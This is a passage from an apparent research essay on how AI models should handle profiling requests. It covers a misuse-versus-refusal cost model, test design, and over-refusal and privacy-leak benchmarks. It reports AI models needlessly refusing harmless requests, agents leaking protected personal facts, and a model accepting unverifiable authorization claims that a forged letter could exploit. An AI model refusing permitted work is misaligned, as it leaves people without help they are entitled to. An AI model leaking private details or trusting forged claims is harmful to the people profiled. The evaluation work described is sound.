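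The security tester's letter covers the company's own information. The US standards agency NIST warns in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) that deceiving particular employees in a test can embarrass them, and says that the results should be used to improve the organization's security, not to single people out. A tester can often leave out the name of the person who fell for a false invoice and report only that the accounts team would pay one. If the test needs names, the assistant can supply work details after the company confirms the letter, but not the bookkeeper's home address.

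### Comparing the methods

We can compare the three methods directly using the earlier invented numbers for Harbour Dental's payment chart, with 980 honest requesters and 20 fraudsters. Disclosing the manager's name brings 1 unit of gain per honest requester and 5 units of harm per fraudster. For the payment approver's name, the gain is 0.2 units and the harm is 100. The rates at which people state a harmless purpose or pass a check are unchanged.

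| Policy | Gain | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone both names | 1,176 | 2,100 | −924 |
| Give both names to anyone who states a harmless purpose | 1,117 | 1,890 | −773 |
| Give both names to verified requesters and nothing to others | 432 | 105 | 327 |
| Give everyone the manager's name only | 980 | 100 | 880 |
| Give everyone the manager's name, and verified requesters the approver's too | 1,052 | 200 | 852 |

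Asking about purpose is barely better than answering everyone. Verification is much harder to get past by lying, but it also turns away 620 honest people, which cancels most of the gain. The output limit does best, although it gives every fraudster the manager's name.

Surprisingly, adding verification to the limit makes things slightly worse. The 360 honest people who pass gain 72 units in total from the approver's name, but the one fraudster who passes uses it to do 100 units of harm. Adding verification helps only if the name is worth more than about 0.28 units to each honest person who passes (100 ÷ 360). It might be, if most of them are checking their own clinic. At 0.5 units each, the combined policy's net benefit rises to 960. For the clinic's manager, however, the detail worth unlocking is which pages reveal the name.

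An output limit also intrudes least on the requester's privacy, since they don't have to explain the request or show a passport. And it best protects people who appear in someone else's profile, such as the clinic's bookkeeper, because it applies regardless of why the requester is asking or who has agreed.

### A workable order

These comparisons suggest the following order for a profile request:

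1. Answer the low-risk parts at once, without asking anything. These include published professional work, company accounts, an official's public conduct and the procedures that the requester may need.
2. Leave out the dangerous fields by default. For people, these are a private home address, current location, routine, family members, hidden pseudonyms and inferred sensitive traits. For organizations, they are mainly who can move money and when.
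3. Suggest someone who can properly find or use the missing fact, such as a process server or a tracing service.
4. Ask a question only if the reply would narrow or improve the answer.
5. Offer verification for the few details that the target needs and that a check can protect.

If the requester reveals a wish to hurt the target, the assistant should stop at whichever step it has reached. It should also use the same words to describe what it leaves out whether or not it found anything, so that the requester can't tell which is the case.

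A detail belongs in the last step only if the check would stop the people most likely to misuse it. The pages that reveal Harbour Dental's payment approver pass this test, because a typical invoice fraudster is a stranger who can't edit the clinic's domain record. If Mara signs in to her forum account, the assistant can reasonably show her which posts point to her real name. Her weekly timetable fails the test, because the person most likely to misuse it may have her phone. However well she proves who she is, the assistant should instead advise her on searching her own blog for those details.

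Most people would never reach the last step. The publisher and the supplier would be finished after the first, and so would most tenants.

### The case against this order

The order places the greatest burden on the people who have the most to fear. A supplier gets a complete answer in a minute, while a woman whose stalker has moved gets a list of offices to phone and may have to pay a process server. Her stalker may be able to buy her address from a data broker for a few dollars.

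The item-by-item rule hides this problem because it rests on the assumption that anyone the assistant turns away never gets the fact. Suppose 1,000 people ask where someone lives, and 20 are hostile. Having the address gives each honest person 1 unit of benefit and allows each hostile person to do 100 units of harm. Withholding it seems right, because it prevents 2,000 units of harm while forgoing 980 units of benefit.

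Now suppose that 80% of the hostile people find the address elsewhere, because they want it badly, but only 40% of the honest ones do. Withholding it prevents 400 units of harm by stopping four hostile people, but loses 588 units of gain by also stopping 588 honest people. The limit now does more harm than good, and the honest people who go without the address are mostly those with too little money or energy to keep looking.

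This is a good argument against withholding facts that are easy to find and not very dangerous, such as the business address of a landlord's company. It is weaker when the harm is severe. In the example, withholding the address is still right if each hostile requester would do more than 147 units of harm (588 ÷ 4), and a home address can get someone killed. The argument is weakest for routines. Brokers sell addresses, but a stalker can't normally buy a timetable that someone would have to infer from two years of blog posts, so more of the people an assistant turns away will go without it. It is hard to measure how many do, because a company can't see where people go after its assistant declines.

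A victim who has tried the police and can't afford a process server still needs the address to have her order delivered. A company could help her by giving victim-support organizations verified access, so that an adviser who has met her could run the search and pass the result to the police. The adviser might sometimes believe the wrong person, as police and courts do, but would have much more information than a few typed sentences provide.

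## Measuring misuse and needless refusals together

A company that adopts rules like these needs to check whether its assistant follows them. The refusal rate, the share of requests that the assistant declines, is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show whose requests the assistant declined.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for Harbour Dental's payment chart, of whom 20 are hostile and 980 are honest. A filter that refuses 90% of the hostile requesters and 5% of the honest ones will refuse 18 hostile people and 49 honest ones. So 73% of its refusals are mistakes, even though it handles most people in each group correctly.

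The filter refuses 6.7% of requests overall. An assistant that refused 67 out of 1,000 people at random would have the same refusal rate but would usually stop only one or two fraudsters.

The share of refusals that are mistakes doesn't work as a single score, because it depends on the mix of hostile and honest requests in the test. If a filter refuses 90 of 100 hostile requests and 5 of 100 honest ones, only about 5% of its refusals are mistakes. A company therefore has to measure separately how often the filter answers hostile requests and how often it refuses honest ones, then apply both rates to the mix of requests it expects.

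### The cost of each kind of error

Let *p* be the hostile share of requests, *m* the probability that the assistant answers a hostile one, and *f* the probability that it refuses an honest one. Let *H* be the harm from answering one hostile requester and *L* the loss from refusing one honest requester. Then

*expected loss per request = p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × L*

With 2% of requesters hostile, the average loss per request is 0.02 × *H* if the assistant answers everyone and 0.98 × *L* if it refuses everyone. As before, refusing everyone is better than answering everyone only if *H* is more than 49 times *L*. With the filter, the average loss is 0.002 × *H* + 0.049 × *L*. The table shows the total loss over 1,000 requests for three sizes of harm, counting each lost answer as 1 unit.

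| Policy | Each fraud does 2 units of harm | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 40 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Use the filter | 53 | 249 | 2,049 |
| Refuse everyone | 980 | 980 | 980 |

The filter is the best of the three when a fraud does between about 2.7 and 466 times as much harm as a lost answer. Above that range, the harm done by the two fraudsters who get past the filter outweighs the benefit of the answers it allows.

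The same filter would do worse on requests for a private person's schedule if half the requesters were hostile. Of 500 hostile requesters, 50 would get through, and refusing everyone would be better if each of those 50 did more than 9.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Stalking easily exceeds that threshold, so error rates that are acceptable for payment charts can be much too high for schedules.

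A test can measure the two error rates, *m* and *f*. It can't measure *p*, because the testers decide how many hostile requests to write. *H* and *L* are judgements. A company can estimate *p* roughly from the accounts it bans and the complaints it receives, though neither includes the stalkers nobody noticed. If the company publishes *m* and *f*, outsiders can use their own values for *p*, *H* and *L*.

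The formula also assumes that the assistant either answers or refuses. An assistant trained on safe-completions, or one that follows the order in the previous section, often gives a partial answer. Testers then have to add up the harm from each dangerous item it includes and the loss from each useful item it leaves out.

### Building a test set

A good test keeps the task and the target the same and changes only what the assistant knows about the requester. For Harbour Dental's payment chart, four versions would cover the main possibilities.

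| Version | What the assistant knows | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verified self-audit | The requester has proved control of the clinic's domain | The ordinary limited answer, plus the pages that reveal who approves payments |
| Claimed self-audit | The requester says he manages the clinic | The limited answer, plus advice on checking the clinic's own pages |
| Honest third party | A supplier wants to know where to send an invoice | The limited answer, with the billing address |
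| Stated malice | The requester says he wants to send a false invoice | A refusal |

If the assistant names the payment approver to the self-declared manager but not to the supplier, it has disclosed dangerous information because of an unverified claim. Verifying the manager wastes his time if the assistant then tells him no more than it tells the unverified one.

The version of the request that states a malicious purpose represents only careless attackers. A competent fraudster would claim to be doing a self-audit or pose as a supplier, so the best measure of misuse is how much dangerous material the assistant releases in response to those two versions.

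The targets can be invented people with planted web pages or real people who have agreed to take part. With an invented target such as Mara, the testers know every fact that can be found and can set traps. For example, they might spread her routine over six posts and create a second Mara who lives in another town and has a court record. Serving the pages through a test search tool keeps the false biography off the public web.

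*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used invented people to test how AI agents handle private information in email, calendars and other office software. For each task, it listed the facts the agent should protect and those it could share, and checked that the shareable facts were enough to finish the task. A script confirmed that every protected fact was there to find. A profile test needs both checks. Without them, an assistant might score well on privacy because its search never reached the page containing the protected facts, or badly on helpfulness because the task was impossible.

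Consenting targets make the test more realistic, since real people have old accounts, talkative relatives and out-of-date employer pages, but the results take work to check. Chen and colleagues limited their main experiment to 30 people because they had to verify about 8,000 facts by hand for one tool. Two people did the checking, and they agreed more than 95% of the time on the roughly 30% of samples that both reviewed. Invented targets take less work for most of the test, and a few volunteers can show whether the results carry over to the real web.

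The conversations should run for several turns, with search on. In one script, the requester asks for Mara's schedule and, after a refusal, asks about choirs and trains one at a time. In another, he never mentions a schedule. The testers should count what the whole conversation reveals.

They should also repeat each script, since models don't always give the same answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took harmless requests that six models had refused and sent each one four more times. The share of requests that then received a mix of refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These percentages are rough because borderline replies were hard to classify. Other reasonable ways of counting put GPT-5.6 Sol's share between 1.1% and 29.1%.

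Testing for dangerous releases takes many more repetitions than that. If an assistant releases nothing dangerous in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 10%. Testers need about 300 clean runs to show that an assistant reveals a private person's routine less than 1% of the time.

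The test report should name the product, the model, the date and the kind of account. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high risk. A tester who has spent a week sending stalking requests from one account might therefore get stricter answers than an ordinary customer.

### Scoring the answers

The first score is the share of useful content the assistant delivers. For each version, the testers list the useful items beforehand, such as the clinic's billing address and the advice to confirm new bank details by phone, and then count how many the answer contains. A polite paragraph about privacy with none of those items scores zero, even if it doesn't look like a refusal.

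Next, evaluators record every forbidden field that the assistant releases. They should report the share of conversations with at least one release and list the fields released, since one home address matters more than several job titles.

The assistant's clarifying questions need a separate score. A question is needless if no reply to it could justify changing the answer. Testers can check this by running the conversation twice with different replies. If a supplier gets the same company accounts either way, the question wasted his time. If he gets the payment approver's name only when he gives a more sympathetic reason, the assistant is deciding what to disclose based on a purpose it hasn't verified.

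Finally, the testers count facts that the assistant attached to the wrong person, an error that a refusal rate doesn't measure. These would include the second Mara's court record and a real choir that the assistant wrongly decided was Mara's.

It is better to publish the four scores separately than to average them, because a single disclosed address would barely change an average that includes a hundred helpful answers. If the scores are combined, it should be only through the loss formula, where the weights are visible.

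Automatic scoring takes little effort, but it can go wrong even when it only has to recognize a refusal. Many researchers search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Jordan found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from judges who read the replies, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave a lower rate than the judges did, 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because the model tended to refuse in conversational language that the search missed.

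*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a better result for a similar filter. A person read the 67 replies the filter flagged in one set and confirmed that 63 were refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a real answer. But checking only flagged replies can't show how many refusals the filter missed, which was the problem with Opus 5.

String matching is even worse at detecting private facts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticizes earlier training methods that judged privacy only by whether items from a prepared list appeared in the output. A filter that searches for Mara's street would pass an answer that identifies her building some other way. A person or a second model should read each answer alongside the planted facts and mark which facts a reader could work out from it. Guo and colleagues also had their judging model identify the leaked value, where it went and the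 step at which it leaked, which makes the judge's mistakes easier to find.

### Tests of needless refusals

Researchers began measuring over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 of these, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe requests for contrast. Two of its ten types of harmless request concern privacy, but they involve public figures and fictional characters. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 harmless requests written by language models, including about 1,300 hard ones.

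XSTest is now so easy that it doesn't distinguish between models. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models on XSTest, the hard part of OR-Bench, FalseReject (a newer set of harmless requests, from 2025), and HarmBench (a collection of harmful requests). The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
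|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

Haiku 4.5 looks like the safest model when judged by the HarmBench column alone, but the two columns before it make it look like the least useful. Models that refused more harmful requests mostly refused more harmless ones too. Gemini 3 Flash is a partial exception, since it refused about as few harmless requests as Opus 5 but many more harmful ones.

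Opus 5 looks lenient partly because the table counts only refusals that the model wrote. A separate classifier at Anthropic blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, 13.0% of FalseReject and 34.6% of HarmBench. The two together stopped 94.3% of HarmBench and 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard, which moves Opus 5 from the fewest refusals of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard to the third most. Across all of Jordan's requests to Opus 5, the model itself refused 790 times and the classifier blocked 794 times. Of the classifier's blocks, 517 were on requests that the benchmarks label harmless.

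A test of profile requests should count both refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier, and report them separately. The requester gets no help either way, but the company needs to know which one happened, because retraining the model won't fix a classifier that is too strict.

These benchmarks don't show how assistants handle profiling requests, because a reader can label each request in them harmless or harmful from the wording alone. Nobody can label the request for Mara's schedule that way, since Mara and her stalker can send the same words. A model could score perfectly on XSTest and still refuse every publisher who asks for Mara's essays.

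### Tests of privacy leaks

A separate group of benchmarks applies Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to what models disclose. According to *Loose Lips* (2026), the first was ConfAIde, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2024. It tests whether a model recognizes when sharing information would be inappropriate in context. *Loyal Agents* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time.

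PrivacyLens, by Yijia Shao and colleagues (also 2024), tests both how a model answers questions about privacy norms and how it acts on a user's instructions. In the action test, the model receives a record of an agent's work so far and takes the final step, such as sending an email. The paper found that models could describe the norms when asked and still break them when carrying out instructions.

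*PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that PrivacyLens supplies all the background in advance and scores only the agent's last action. This is a serious limitation for profiling, where much of the danger lies in what the agent chooses to search for. In 2025, PrivacyLens-Live moved the same scenarios into working environments with tools and other agents, and found substantially higher privacy risks than in the static version.

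Other successors changed the setting. *AgentDAM* (2025) tests whether agents that browse the web use or disclose more private information than a task requires. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) draws its cases from laws, privacy policies and court decisions. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) extends the tests from text to images. In *Loose Lips*, two agents, each with memories of a user, talk over several turns, because facts can slip out gradually in a cooperative conversation.

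Guo and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark is among the most thorough, with 936 tasks and 2,771 protected facts across 11 applications. In one example, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a record from the candidate's background check that the manager didn't need.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. All 12 completed at least 93% of the tasks, but the share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead, so a result for a model in one product may not hold in another.

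*PrivacyFlow* reports that more useful agents tend to commit more privacy violations. Guo and colleagues' results fit that pattern only loosely. The two Gemini Flash models completed the most tasks and leaked the most, but Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 97.1% and leaked the least, so an agent can evidently complete nearly all of its tasks while avoiding most of the leaks.

These rates describe hard cases rather than ordinary use. The researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. They also labeled a fact as protected only if a model playing three people with different attitudes to privacy agreed each time that sharing it was wrong. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the disputed cases, which are common in profiling.

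Over five runs of each task, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks. If every run had carried an independent 32.5% risk of a leak, about 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once (1 − 0.675⁵). The leaks therefore cluster in certain tasks, some of which leak nearly every time. A stalker who keeps resending the same request may gain less than the 86% figure suggests, but a company that tests each script once will still miss some failures.

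In all of this work, private information mostly leaves a user's own files and reaches the wrong person. A profile request instead brings information from public pages to the requester, so the leak rates don't carry over, but the pattern of leaks is more informative. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of the protected personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of the social security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card details. An assistant with the same pattern would be more likely to tell Mara's stalker which train she takes on Thursdays than to reveal her card number.

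### Privacy in the companies' own tests

AI companies publish safety test results in documents called system cards, and some of these tests cover topics close to profiling. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it updated a set of multi-turn test conversations about tracking and surveillance. Sonnet 5 did about as well overall as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but tended to raise concerns about a request's ultimate goal earlier in the conversation.

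Anthropic counts asking the user a question earlier as an improvement. It is one if the user then reveals that he is following somebody, but the question may be needless if the user is a tenant checking a landlord. A score that measures only misuse doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports results for harmful, harmless and multi-turn requests separately, as a sound test should. Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it did better with the safety instructions used in Anthropic's own chat product.

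The same card says Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This may be the most relevant result in the document for profile requests, because a forged letter from Harbour Dental is such a claim. But Anthropic measured this in a general audit of the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often a false claim would lead the model to reveal someone's private details. The card has headings for child safety, mental health and elections, but none for privacy.

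### The San Diego study

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested their profiling system on ten consenting targets and gave commercial assistants the same task. Their system could not use private accounts, paywalled pages, leaked data or data brokers.

For comparison, a human analyst searched the same public web with no time limit and stopped when the profile seemed complete. The targets then confirmed or corrected disputed facts. Accuracy was the share of claims in a profile that were correct, and coverage was the share of known facts that the profile contained. The researchers also ran their system without its cleanup stage.

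| | Accuracy | Coverage | Claims that their citations support | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81% | 73% | 83% | 1.5 hours |
| Without the cleanup stage | 67% | 70% | 62% | 2 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 100% | 4.2 hours |

The system recovered about twice as many of the known facts per hour as the analyst did, but nearly one in five of its claims was wrong. That error rate is high for someone relying on a 24-page report, especially when some of the wrong claims have citations that don't support them. The cleanup stage improved accuracy but hardly changed how much the system found.

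The comparison probably favors the analyst, because the list of known facts came from the manual search and facts that only the system found were less likely to be on it. The paper describes all ten targets as members of the researchers' own team, although it has only four authors. It also states in its discussion that the automated system gathered information more broadly than manual work, but its table shows the reverse.

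For the second part, the researchers used a standard prompt to tell Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research that the work was a consent-based study and that the target had "explicitly authorized this evaluation". They then asked for a cited profile from public sources, covering professional affiliations, publications, projects and websites, and told the assistant to say so if the person's identity was unclear. They counted a run as successful only if the assistant produced a substantial profile instead of refusing, redirecting the request or returning too little to score.

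The assistants often refused, but the study gives no counts, so nobody can use it to calculate an error rate or compare the two assistants. Even exact counts would have left a lot of uncertainty if there was only one request per target. If an assistant had refused six of ten requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate would have been about 31% to 83%.

The assistants couldn't verify the claim of consent, but the prompt asked mainly for professional information that people publish about themselves. An assistant that follows the order in the previous section would have given that information to anyone and withheld any home address it found. Most of these refusals therefore look needless, whether or not the assistants believed the claim.

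The finding seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who recorded no refusals from models with ordinary web search. The two studies differ in at least five ways, any of which could explain the gap.

The studies tested different products, and Chen and colleagues didn't try Claude or ChatGPT Deep Research. Of the five deep-research products they tried, only Gemini's refused, so refusals depend on the company and not just on the type of product. They also asked the assistants built into social platforms to profile users from a username. Four of these platforms used DeepSeek-R1, in some cases alongside another model. Zhihu's and Feishu's assistants answered directly, Weibo's answered only indirectly, and WeChat's declined, so whatever each platform added to the model probably mattered more than the model itself.

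The San Diego researchers' prompt may have made refusals more likely. Words such as "target individual" and "authorized" suggest an investigation, and an assistant may treat an unprompted assurance of consent as a warning sign. The researchers didn't test a version without that assurance.

The targets differed too. Chen and colleagues supplied a university along with each name, which makes a request look like an ordinary search for a researcher. A name alone gives the assistant no reason to think the person has a public role.

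The San Diego runs also took place later. The dated model versions in Chen and colleagues' test come from March and April 2025, and companies may have tightened their rules on personal data in the months between.

Finally, the studies counted failures differently. Chen and colleagues counted only runs in which a model declined to answer. With search and reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro never declined, but fewer than 4% of the facts it gave were correct. Lin and colleagues also counted redirections and very thin answers as failures, so the same behaviour could raise the failure rate in their study without raising the refusal rate in Chen and colleagues' study.

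To separate these explanations, researchers would have to send both prompts, about both kinds of target, to the same two products in the same week and score every reply the same way. That makes eight combinations, and about 40 requests for each would usually be enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 20% from one of 50%.
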